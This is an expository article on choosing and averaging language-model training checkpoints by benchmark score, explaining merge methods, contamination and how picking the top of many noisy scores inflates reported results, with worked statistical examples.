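# Selecting and merging training checkpoints by benchmark score: overfitting the evaluation suite and validating the choice

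## Checkpoints, benchmark suites and weight averaging

Checkpoint selection means choosing which of the copies of a language model saved during training to release. Checkpoint merging means averaging the weights of several saved copies to make a new model. Developers usually decide which copies to release or merge by comparing their scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) describes it as common practice to track such scores during training and select the copy with the highest one. Always choosing the highest score favors copies that scored well by chance as well as copies that are better.

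### Why a run leaves dozens of nearly equal checkpoints

A language model's weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. At each step, the training program measures how badly the model predicts a batch of text (the loss) and changes the weights slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one of these steps. Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they can resume training when a machine fails during a run of several weeks. They can also use the copies to track progress and to choose among versions of the model.

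*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes Soofi S, a model with about 30 billion weights trained on roughly 27 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The merging experiments alone used 40 different checkpoints from late in the run. In one stretch, these were 4,000 steps apart, or about 100 billion tokens.

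Neighbouring checkpoints this late in training are nearly the same model, yet they score differently. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Extra-Merge*. They measured the loss along the straight line between the weights of neighbouring checkpoints of a small GPT-2 model, saved 500 steps apart, and found that it was clearly lower near the midpoint than at either end. They interpret this as a sign that the model is bouncing between the steep walls of a valley while drifting slowly along the floor, so each checkpoint is saved at an arbitrary point in the bounce.

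A small shift in the weights can change a model's answer when the model is nearly undecided between two options. Nishida and colleagues tracked individual test questions through the training of a 13-billion-parameter model and found that many kept alternating between right and wrong well beyond early training. Suppose 50 questions out of 1,000 go from wrong to right between two checkpoints, and 30 go from right to wrong. The score rises by two percentage points, though the model may be no better at the subject.

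Real swings are about that size. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied across a range of 1.7 points within the final 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models. Nishida and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 2.9 points on multiple-choice tasks, and 0.6 points on the average over all task categories, across the last fifth of the checkpoints in the 13-billion-parameter run. The average is steadier because swings on different tasks partly cancel. Some of that spread is presumably real progress, since the model was still learning. The fluctuation did not decline steadily with model size across seven sizes from 150 million to 13 billion parameters. *MaP* (2025) reports that the score curves of models trained on different data kept crossing late in training, so the apparent winner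 depended on which checkpoint was used for the comparison.

### The annealing phase

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Many recent runs use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the rate climbs quickly to a peak, stays there for most of the run, and then falls in a phase called learning-rate decay, or annealing. For Soofi S, the rate reached 0.001 after 254 steps and stayed there for 20 trillion tokens. It then fell a hundredfold over the next 5 trillion and stayed at that low rate for another 1.58 trillion. In the valley picture, smaller steps make the model bounce less and settle towards the floor.

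Developers often change the training data at the same time. Droste and colleagues switched to their best web text and raised the share of code and German. Across the annealing checkpoints, the model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 9.0 on MMLU-STEM, a test of science and mathematics knowledge. Late checkpoints therefore differ because of both real improvement and bounce, and a single score does not separate the two.

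Checkpoints merged for release usually come from the annealing phase, as did those in all 22 merges that Droste and colleagues evaluated. By then the checkpoints have seen nearly all the training data, and their weights are close enough together for an average to make sense. Early in training, the weights can be too far apart. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team averaged ten checkpoints spaced 16 billion tokens apart when a model had seen only 204 billion tokens, and the result scored below the unmerged model. The team did get good merges from the constant-rate phase once the weights had stabilised, so merging doesn't require annealing.

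### From items to a suite score

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Each question is called an item, and accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. A benchmark suite is a collection of benchmarks that a team scores together. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a suite of 43 tasks, which the model's developers grouped by ability, such as mathematics, code and multiple-choice science.

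The simplest way to combine a suite's scores into one number is to take their unweighted average. For example, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 94.7, 70.8, 57.6, 53.8 and 95.5 on the five benchmarks in its multiple-choice science group, for an average of 74.5. Every benchmark counts equally, whatever its length. If one has 100 items and another has 10,000, a single lucky answer on the short benchmark moves the average a hundred times as far as one on the long benchmark. Noisy benchmarks can therefore dominate, which is why the Olmo 3 developers removed a test of predicting a program's output from their code average. ByteDance's team instead used a weighted average over 16 benchmarks, and Droste and colleagues averaged each candidate's rank on four measures.

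Accuracy scores each item as right or wrong. Bits per byte is a finer measure, based on how much probability the model gives to the correct answer. The version used for Olmo 3 takes the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, in bits, and divides it by the number of bytes in the answer, which for plain English text is the number of characters. Lower is better. For example, the answer "Paris" is five bytes long. A checkpoint that gives it a probability of 1/8 needs 3 bits, or 0.6 bits per byte, and a later checkpoint that gives it 1/4 needs 2 bits, or 0.4 bits per byte. Accuracy would miss this improvement if both checkpoints chose the same option on a multiple-choice test.

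*Parameter Golf* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole body of text by dividing total bits by total bytes. It explains that it uses bytes rather than tokens because models split text into tokens differently. A token averages about 2.4 bytes with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and about 3.7 with one of 8,192, so losses per token are not comparable between them. Checkpoints from one run share a vocabulary, so for them bits per byte is useful mainly because it changes gradually where accuracy jumps.

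### What a merge is

A merge is a model whose weights are a weighted average of several checkpoints' weights. Some authors call it a soup. If θ₁ to θ_N stand for the weights of N checkpoints, the merge is

θ_merge = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Nθ_N, with w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N = 1.

"Weights" here can mean either the θs, which are the billions of numbers inside each model, or the ws, which are the few fractions that set how much each checkpoint contributes. The same fractions apply to every number in the model. The checkpoints must have the same architecture, as those from a single run automatically do. The result is one ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the checkpoints, unlike an ensemble, in which several models answer each question and vote.

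For four checkpoints, the common weighting schemes look like this:

| Scheme | Oldest | Second | Third | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linearly increasing (1 : 2 : 3 : 4) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Exponentially decaying, halving with each step back (1 : 2 : 4 : 8) | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Suppose one model parameter has the values 0.10, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.13 in the four checkpoints. The equal merge sets it to 0.120, the linear merge to 0.123 and the exponential merge to 0.124.

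Two formulas are called exponential weighting, and *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* contains both. One gives the newest checkpoint the weight α and multiplies by 1 − α for each step back. With α = 0.2 and four checkpoints, the weights from oldest to newest are 0.17, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.34 after rescaling to sum to one. The other keeps a running average that starts with the oldest checkpoint. At each step, it adds the next checkpoint with weight α and gives the average so far weight 1 − α. With the same α, the weights are 0.51, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.20, so the oldest checkpoint makes up about half of the merge. Listing the weights therefore describes such a merge more clearly than giving α alone.

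In the ByteDance experiments, linear weights did best early in training. The differences between weighting schemes later shrank, and the team settled on equal weights for their simplicity and stability. Zhou and colleagues also got their lowest and steadiest loss from equal weights on the small GPT-2 model. If the schemes are nearly equivalent by the end of a run, comparing their benchmark scores will mostly pick up noise.

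### The selection procedure

Put together, the whole procedure has four steps.

1. Score the late checkpoints on the benchmark suite. This is the first use of the items.
2. Keep the checkpoints with the best scores. The same items are now in use again, because their results decide which checkpoints survive.
3. Merge the survivors in several ways, with different weights and different subsets. Nobody scores anything at this step, but every merge inherits the choice made in step 2.
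4. Score the merges on the same suite and keep the best one. Here the items come back twice more, once to produce the scores and once to pick the winner.

Often the team then also publishes the winner's score from step 4 as its measured performance. The selection set consists of the items whose scores influence any of these choices. The candidate pool consists of all the checkpoints and merges that the team scored and could have chosen.

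In the Soofi S report, Droste and colleagues scored 22 merges with the same benchmark software and tasks that they had already used to select a single late checkpoint. One merge was an equal average of three checkpoints that they had picked by their evaluation results. The best-ranked merge was 0.24 points above the selected checkpoint on the German accuracy average and 0.11 points below it on the English one. The team judged this no clear improvement and kept the single checkpoint. With a German-only suite, the same rule would have favoured the merge because of a difference of only 0.24 points.

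### Selection inflation and contamination

Selection inflation is the chosen model's score on the selection set minus its expected score on new items of the same kind. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning (a later training stage, in which rewards for good answers steer the updates), contains a small example. The researchers had been picking peak checkpoints by their scores on 36 questions. With so few questions, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of about 16 points either way, far more than the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints. When the researchers measured the peaks again on 500 samples, the scores were 7 to 11 points lower. The version of the model that had looked best was still the best of its family, but the earlier margins did not hold up.

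The inflation comes from selection, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be one that chance raised. It can occur even if no test questions leaked into the training data.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close paraphrases of them, in the training data. Soofi S is also an example of this. Its developers included paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks in the annealing data. One of these benchmarks was GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that has no training portion. Its publishers distribute the entire test under the default label "train", and the data pipeline selected by label, so paraphrased test questions went into the training mixture in English and German. Over the annealing checkpoints, the score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4. This gain was within the range of gains on other benchmarks,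 so nothing looked wrong. Outside readers of the published dataset found the leak. It is unknown how much of the 11-point rise came from it.

Contamination affects the model's weights, so the GPQA score would have been suspect even if the Soofi S team had saved only one checkpoint. By contrast, choosing the checkpoint before looking at any scores avoids selection inflation. Holding out half of a benchmark's items until the choice is final exposes selection inflation, because those items played no part in the choice. It would not have exposed the GPQA contamination, because the whole test had leaked, including any items held out.

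## Ways to choose and merge checkpoints, ordered by how much they use benchmark scores

How much selection can inflate a merge's score depends partly on how many candidates the team scored and whether it reported the score on the same items it used to choose. Published methods differ widely on both. In a fixed-rule merge, the team decides which checkpoints to combine and how much weight to give each before scoring any candidate, while in a searched merge it makes those decisions by comparing benchmark scores. Some of the methods below combine checkpoints from one training run and others combine separately trained models, but scores can influence the choice in the same way in both cases.

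### A fixed rule: the last six checkpoints

SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model whose pre-training ended by averaging the final six checkpoints. These were 25 training steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, apart, so all six fell within about 8 billion tokens, a thousandth of the pre-training total. The learning rate had by then settled at about a tenth of its peak. The team weighted the average towards more recent checkpoints, using a formula it writes as 1 − √·.

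This recipe doesn't require a benchmark, but the team mentions two comparisons. It found it beneficial to average the router too (the part of the model that decides which of its sub-networks handle each token), and it found the merge consistently stronger than any single checkpoint in the window. The team gives no scores for either comparison and doesn't say whether it fixed the number of checkpoints, their spacing and the formula in advance. If it did, it had only one merge to choose from, or two counting the version without an averaged router, so chance could have helped very little. If it tried several windows and kept the best, the same six-checkpoint average would be a searched merge.

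### The greedy soup

Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced the greedy soup in 2022, for models fine-tuned from a common starting point with different settings. The procedure consults a held-out score at every step:

1. Score each model on the held-out set and sort the models from best to worst.
2. Start the soup with the best one.
3. Add the next model, average all the ingredients equally and score the result. Keep the addition only if the held-out score does not fall.
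4. Continue to the end of the list.

Scoring N models individually and then scoring N − 1 trial merges takes 2N − 1 evaluations, or 19 for ten models. Suppose three checkpoints score 62.0, 61.5 and 61.0. Averaging the weights of the first two gives a model that scores 62.4, so the second is kept. Adding the third lowers the score to 62.1, so it is left out, and the final soup contains only the first two.

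A greedy soup can never score below its best ingredient on the held-out set used to build it, because the procedure discards any addition that lowers the score. Since this result is guaranteed, a team needs to test the soup on other items to find out whether it is better than its ingredients.

The rule does protect against bad merges. In *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) merged two early checkpoints of Baichuan2, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters, taken after 220 and 440 billion training tokens. On C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, the equal average scored 24.10, barely above the weaker checkpoint's 23.89 and far below the stronger one's 34.12. The greedy soup scored exactly 34.12, as it would if it left out the weaker checkpoint.

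### Bayesian optimisation of a pair's weights

A greedy soup decides which models go in but averages them equally. Liu and colleagues searched for the weights as well, for one pair of neighbouring checkpoints at a time:

θ_merge = λθ_new + (1 − λ)θ_previous

The search picks a value of λ, merges the checkpoints and scores the result on held-out data. It then fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far, which gives a smooth curve with a band of uncertainty around it. The next λ is one where the curve is high or the band is wide. This repeats for a set number of rounds, which the paper does not report. For one pair of checkpoints, the search settled on a λ between 0.87 and 0.89, so the merge was mostly the newer checkpoint.

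In at least one experiment, the held-out data came from C-Eval's validation items, so the items used for the search may have been separate from those used for reporting. But the authors had already designed the method using pilot experiments on test data. They scored merges of all 55 pairs of 11 checkpoints on the test sets of C-Eval and CMMLU (another Chinese knowledge benchmark). They also tried merges of three and four checkpoints, and 100 values of λ for each of two pairs. Based on these results, they decided to merge pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from late in training, and then reported their main results on the same two benchmarks and two others.

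The pilot also suggests that the exact λ matters little late in training. For the last pair of checkpoints, 76% of the values tried gave a merge that beat the better checkpoint on C-Eval. For an earlier pair that differed greatly in quality, only 13% did.

The gains from the search are small compared with the inconsistencies in the paper's numbers. On C-Eval, the optimised merge of the checkpoints at 1,980 and 2,200 billion tokens scored 56.17, which was 0.44 points above the best competing method. The greedy soup of the same two checkpoints is listed at 55.63 in the main comparison and 56.65 in the pilot. The later checkpoint appears twice in the main results, with scores of 21.99 and 19.64 on GSM8K (grade-school word problems). When the search used a quarter of the C-Eval validation data, the final score was 56.61, compared with 55.80 for three quarters and 56.23 for all of it. The paper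 concludes that a small held-out set is enough, but it is equally plausible that differences of half a point are mostly noise.

The 2024 paper's strongest result is a test on other benchmarks. The authors chose λ on C-Eval alone and scored the merge on three other benchmarks. It beat the last checkpoint's scores from the paper's main results on all three: 56.91 against 56.78 on CMMLU, 55.29 against 53.97 on MMLU (English exam questions) and 24.40 against 21.00 on GSM8K. On MMLU, it also beat the merge whose λ they had tuned on MMLU, which scored 54.56. This fits better with many weights being about equally good, and most of the benefit coming from averaging, than with the search finding the best weight for each benchmark. *Maximizing Intermediate Checkpoint Value in LLM Pretraining with Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a version presented at the ICML conference, repeats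 the claim that merges tuned on one dataset also perform well on others.

### Metrics-weighted averaging

Another way to set the weights is to use numbers the training run has already produced. Yu and Choi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, weighted each checkpoint by the inverse of its training loss or by the number of steps it had trained for. They applied this to adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained while the main model stays unchanged.

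Late in a training run, checkpoints have such similar losses that inverse-loss weights come out nearly equal. Yu and Choi therefore multiply each weight by a penalty, p raised to the power q^r, where r is the checkpoint's rank by loss (0 for the best). For three checkpoints with losses of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, inverse loss alone gives weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. With the penalty, using p = 0.7 and q = 1.5, the weights become 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25.

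That formula doesn't use benchmark scores, but the researchers used them to choose the best merge. In the mathematics experiment, they first scored equal averages of the last 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 checkpoints on GSM8K and a harder variant called GSM-Plus. They kept the best one or two, tried wider spacing between the checkpoints, shortlisted again, and then tried several values of p for each remaining merge with both kinds of weighting. They don't say how many merges they tried in total, but the ones they name come to at least 12. They report results on the same two benchmarks they used to choose at every step.

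The winner scored 22.83 on a weighted average of the two benchmarks, and the final checkpoint scored 22.43. The authors report this 0.40-point difference as a 1.76% improvement. They later had to rescore some of the same checkpoints on different GPUs. The score of the last checkpoint used in the merges rose by 0.61 points, from 21.73 to 22.34. On GSM8K alone, the final checkpoint rose from 30.25 to 31.84. The method may still work, but a 0.40-point advantage for the best of a dozen or more merges is weak evidence for it when changing the hardware can move a score by more than that.

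### Evolutionary search over 16 discarded models

In *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them*, Khalifa, Tan and colleagues (2024) merged models of 104 billion parameters from Cohere's development pipeline. They had 16 models, each from a separate training run. Half came from supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and half from preference optimisation (training on comparisons between answers). The fine-tuned models tended to be better at code and the preference-optimised models at following instructions, and the aim was to combine both strengths in one model. With 16 models, there are too many combinations of merging weights to try by hand.

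The authors chose the merge weights with CMA-ES, an algorithm that draws a set of 16 weights at random from a distribution centred on its current best estimate. The authors score the resulting merge, and the algorithm then moves and reshapes the distribution towards weights that have scored well. The search started from equal weights and ran for 50 rounds, with one merge in each. The authors also gave the algorithm the scores of the 16 individual models and two simple merges, so each search used 68 scored candidates. Each search maximised the plain average of two or three benchmarks, and the authors report results on those same benchmarks.

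It also reports two tasks that the search never used. MT-Bench is a set of conversations in which another model rates the answers out of 10. LBPP is a set of Python programming problems that tests much the same ability as MBPP, the programming benchmark in three of the four searches. Benchmarks like LBPP, which cover the same abilities but aren't used for selection, form a transfer set. The table gives the searched merge's lead over an equally weighted average of all 16 models.

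| Benchmarks in the search | Lead on their average (points) | Lead on MT-Bench (out of 10) | Lead on LBPP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (code), IFEval (following instructions) | +2.0 | −0.06 | +2.5 |
| MBPP, MUSR (multistep reasoning) | +1.7 | +0.10 | −1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge), IFEval | +1.2 | −0.04 | +1.9 |
| MBPP, IFEval, GSM8K | +2.1 | −0.03 | +1.2 |

The searched merge led on the average score being optimised in every search. On MT-Bench it was level with the equal-weight merge. On LBPP it was ahead in three of the four searches, but all the LBPP scores in the paper are consistent with a test of 161 problems, so even the 2.5-point lead would be only four problems. Khalifa and colleagues also compared it with an equal-weight merge of the best model on each benchmark. On LBPP, the searched merge tied with that one in all three two-benchmark searches and won by 1.2 points in the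 fourth search.

The authors conclude that the search did not compromise performance on other tasks, and their results support that. But the results do not show that the gain of one to two points carried over to those tasks. Scores on the optimised benchmarks cannot show this either, because the search used the same items to pick its winner.

The winning merges gave some weight to almost every model. One gave a weight of 0.09, more than an equal share, to a model that scored zero on MUSR, one of the two benchmarks the search was optimising. Khalifa and colleagues take this as a sign that seemingly bad models can improve a merge. They may be right, but 50 trials are few for a search over 15 free weights that starts from equal shares, so some of those weights may only reflect where the search stopped.

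### MERGE3: scoring merges on a few items

Scoring hundreds of merges on a full benchmark takes a lot of computation. An earlier evolutionary method by Takuya Akiba and colleagues used 1,000 trials, which would take over a month on a single consumer graphics card. *MERGE3* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) cut the computation for scoring about fiftyfold by testing each candidate on a small random sample of items, such as 20, 50 or 100.

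A raw score on 20 items would be nearly useless for this purpose. At an accuracy of 50%, its standard error is about 11 percentage points. The authors therefore predict how each merge would do on the items it has not answered, with item response theory, the statistical model behind many standardised tests. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·γ + β)),

where γ stands for the model's abilities, α for the abilities that the item calls for and β for its difficulty. The authors estimate α and β from public leaderboard results. To estimate γ for the parent models, they have each parent answer the full dataset. They then assume that a merge's abilities are a weighted mix of its parents' abilities, so that the merge's answers on the small sample only have to determine the mix.

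In its basic form, the estimated score combines a merge's actual results on the sampled items with predicted results on the rest. Suppose a merge gets 13 of 20 sampled items right in a dataset of 1,000, and its predicted average on the other 980 is 60%. The estimate is then (13 + 588) / 1,000, or 60.1%. The search keeps the merges with the best estimates, alters and recombines them, and scores the next generation the same way. On a Japanese version of GSM8K, Mencattini and colleagues report that a search using 2% of the data reached accuracy competitive with a search on the full dataset.

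The other 98% of the items also influenced the search, because the parents answered them and those answers helped shape every estimate the search used. A fresh test of the winner would need items that neither the parents nor the merges had answered during the search.

### Souper-Model: an expert for each category

*Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta that first appeared in November 2025, uses benchmark scores at every stage. Its method, Soup of Category Experts, relies on many benchmarks having categories and different models being good at different ones. The main example is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models can call software tools correctly.

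1. Take the scores of many models in each category and work out how strongly each pair of categories correlates. On BFCL, models that do well in one kind of multi-turn conversation nearly always do well in the others (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98). Results on the basic multi-turn category say almost nothing about results on requests collected from real users (0.07).
2. Keep the categories that correlate only weakly with at least one other category. In each of these, pick the model with the highest score as the expert.
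3. Merge the experts with every combination of weights from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, that adds up to one. Try equal weights as well.
4. Keep the merge with the highest average over all the categories.

Three experts allow 36 combinations of weights, or 37 with the equal average. The 70-billion-parameter experiment began with four models from the public leaderboard, and the authors also scored an equal average of all four. The four models and 38 merges make 42 candidates, not counting the other leaderboard entries the authors could have started from.

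| BFCL accuracy (%) | 70 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 78.45 | 72.37 |
| Equal average of all candidate models | 68.33 | 69.80 |
| Equal average of the chosen experts | 78.40 | 74.01 |
| Experts with searched weights | 80.68 | 76.50 |

An equal average of only the chosen experts beat an equal average of all the candidates by about 10 points at 70 billion parameters and about 4 at 8 billion. Dropping the weakest model does not explain the larger gain, because the 70-billion-parameter experts included the weakest of the four candidates, at 54.49, and left out one that scored 62.32. But the equal average of those experts was no better than the best single model, and the merge took its 2.23-point lead over that model entirely from a search over the averaging weights. The search was also needed on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, where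 the best single model scored 50.9, the equal average of the experts 47.8 and the searched merge 51.7.

The authors made these choices using the same benchmark on which they report results, and they say so. They had intended to choose on a validation set and keep the test set for the final score, but none of their benchmarks is split this way, so they used the leaderboard scores directly.

To check for overfitting, Maiti and colleagues ran the BFCL merges on three unrelated benchmarks: HellaSwag (completing sentences with common sense), IFEval and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The merges never scored more than 1.08 points below their best ingredient, which they call strong evidence against overfitting. This is good evidence that tuning for BFCL did not damage the models, but it has little bearing on whether 80.68 is too high. A merge could gain two points on BFCL by luck and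 still complete sentences as well as before. Running the merges on new function-calling tasks would test for this directly.

Other evidence more strongly suggests that part of the gain is real. The 8-billion-parameter merge roughly matched its strongest ingredient on multi-turn accuracy (70.0% against 69.5%). It also beat that model by about 8 points on requests from real users and by 15 on recognising when no tool applies, two areas where the other ingredients were much stronger than it was. Luck among a few dozen merges is unlikely to produce differences that large. In a separate experiment, about 100 randomly chosen merges averaged 52.75% on BFCL, against 49.85% for about 500 unmerged checkpoints. The last two points or so of the gain, which came from the search over weights, most need a test on new items.

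### The methods compared

The counts below cover individual models as well as merges wherever the authors give enough detail.

| Method | Candidates scored | Data used to choose | Data reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last six checkpoints (SK Telecom) | One merge, if the team fixed the recipe in advance | None stated | No scores for the merge against its ingredients |
| Greedy soup | N models and N − 1 merges | Held-out set | Up to the team; needs separate items |
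| Bayesian optimisation (Liu and colleagues) | 55 pairs and 200 weightings in the pilot; search rounds not given | C-Eval and CMMLU test sets in the pilot, held-out data in the search | C-Eval, CMMLU, MMLU, GSM8K |
| Metrics-weighted averaging, mathematics (Yu and Choi) | At least 12 merges | GSM8K, GSM-Plus | The same two |
| Evolutionary search (Khalifa and colleagues) | 16 models and 52 merges per search | Average of two or three benchmarks | The same benchmarks, plus MT-Bench and LBPP |
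| MERGE3 (Mencattini and colleagues) | Every merge in every generation | Small random sample, plus the parents' answers to the full dataset | Includes GSM8K in several languages |
| Soup of Category Experts, 70 billion parameters (Maiti and colleagues) | 4 models and 38 merges | BFCL | BFCL, plus unrelated benchmarks |

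## How choosing the top score inflates it

Suppose two checkpoints would each get 70% of an endless supply of similar questions right. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, they will rarely tie. If a team releases the higher scorer and publishes its score, that score will on average be too high. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. Over many repetitions, the two scores average 70%, so the higher one exceeds 70% on average by half the average gap.

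Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Smith and Winkler described the same effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their example (reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*), three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with an error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the highest score among several equally good candidates will, on average, exceed their true value, whatever the shape of the noise, as long as the scores vary.

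### Shared luck and a candidate's own luck

The size of the effect depends on which errors the candidates have in common. The score of candidate k on a benchmark has three parts:

m_k = q_k + c + η_k

Here q_k is the candidate's true quality, meaning its expected accuracy on new items of the same kind. The error c is shared because all candidates answer the same items. If the benchmark happens to contain easy questions, every candidate's score goes up. The error η_k is the candidate's own luck on these items. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use this split to study systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that score best.

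The shared error, c, adds the same amount to every candidate's score, so it cannot change which candidate wins. Only the candidates' individual errors can, and the formulas below use the standard deviation of those errors, e.

A team can estimate e by counting discordant items, which are items that one of two compared models gets right and the other gets wrong. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference between their scores. If the two models are equally good, each discordant item is a coin flip that moves the difference up or down by one item. With n items, of which a fraction d are discordant, the difference has a standard deviation of √(d/n). The two own errors contribute equally to its variance, so

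e = √(d / 2n).

With 1,000 items and 10% discordance, the difference between two checkpoints' scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, and e is 0.71 points. If the checkpoints are equally good, the average gap between their scores is 0.80 points, and the higher score is too high by an average of 0.40 points.

Ten percent is a plausible figure for late checkpoints. *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) compared two checkpoints of a model that writes hardware code. Their pass rates clearly differed on nearly 15% of the problems, even though the learning rate was low and the training loss was falling steadily. Pass rates rose on as many problems as they fell on, as expected if neither checkpoint is better overall. Pass rates over repeated attempts aren't quite the same as single right or wrong answers, so this result supports only the order of magnitude.

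Part of a candidate's own luck can come from how it produces answers, because many models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently on a second run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separated this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions, and found that the randomness of the answers usually mattered more in comparisons between models. In one comparison of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the noise from the choice of questions was about a sixth as large. Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total noise in that comparison to about a quarter of its size. Averaging would therefore reduce e considerably in such a case, but it can't remove the part that depends on the questions.

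### Why the shared error still matters

For a model with 70% accuracy, the standard error of a score on 1,000 items is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 points. In the example, a checkpoint's own error has a standard deviation of 0.71 points and the shared error has one of 1.26 points. Their variances add up to the total (0.71² + 1.26² ≈ 1.45²). Most of the uncertainty in the published score therefore comes from the shared error, which did not affect the choice of checkpoint.

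If the items are easy enough to raise every checkpoint's score by 1.3 points, the difference between checkpoints that score 71.0 and 70.0 is unaffected, but a published 71.0 would be 1.3 points too high even without any selection. On fresh items, this shared error is as likely to be negative as positive. Hu and Tang point out that this need not hold for a reused set. If a team has spent months adjusting its training data to do well on the same benchmark, all the checkpoints may have gained on those particular items, and comparing the checkpoints with one another would not reveal the gain.

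It is better to score all candidates on the same items, because the error they share cancels. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, simulated this with eight configurations of a 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro. When all eight answered the same 64 items, the best score exceeded the true accuracy of the best configuration by 3.1 points on average. When each configuration answered eight items of its own, for the same total of 64 items drawn, the excess was 18.9 points. Much of the difference arises because each score then rests on an eighth as many items, but some candidates also get easier items than others.

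### The best of K equal candidates

If K candidates are equally good, the one with the highest score is simply the one with the largest own error. Its score is too high by

e × κ_K,

where κ_K (kappa) is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the integral for calculating it. For the maximum it becomes

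κ_K = K ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx.

In this formula, φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The factor Φ(x)^(K−1) is the probability that the other K − 1 draws all fall below x, and the formula multiplies by K because any of the K draws can be the largest. A University of Washington table lists the values for samples of up to 39 draws, and the integral gives the values for larger samples.

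| Candidates (K) | κ_K | Overstatement with e = 0.71 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 |

If a team scores 20 equally good checkpoints on 1,000 items, and the results of any two differ on about 10% of the items, the winner's score will be 1.3 points too high on average. Releasing the winner would be no better than releasing one of the 20 at random.

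The inflation grows quickly over the first few candidates and then slowly. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) calculates the effect for classifiers that are all 90% accurate and make independent mistakes on 3,000 items. The best of 100 scores 91.35% on average, and the best of 5,000 scores 91.96%, only 0.6 points more. Cutting the number of candidates from 20 to 10 removes less than a fifth of the inflation, while quadrupling the number of items halves it.

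Some texts replace κ_K with √(2 ln K), which is easier to calculate. Hu and Tang warn that the shortcut works only for large K. For four candidates it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03, and for 20 it would raise an estimated overstatement of 1.3 points to 1.7.

### When some candidates really are better

Real checkpoints differ in quality as well as luck. Let s be the standard deviation of the true qualities q_k among the candidates. The measured scores then vary for both reasons, and their variance is

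σ² = s² + e².

The winner's score is on average σκ_K above the average of all the candidates. To find how much of this lead is real, let

h² = s² / σ²

be the share of the variance that comes from true quality. If both quality and luck follow bell curves, a candidate that leads the average by some amount is, on average, truly better by h² times that amount. The rest is luck, so the winner's score is too high by

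(1 − h²) × σ × κ_K.

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) derives an equivalent expression in a general model of selection by fallible judges. When s = 0, h² is zero and σ equals e, which gives the earlier formula.

Suppose the 20 checkpoints have a true spread of s = 0.5 points. Then σ² is 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75, σ is 0.87 and h² is one third. The winner leads the average checkpoint by 1.62 points, of which 0.54 is real and 1.08 is luck.

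| True spread s (points) | h² | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.62 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.29 | 1.52 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 3.96 | 3.52 | 0.44 |

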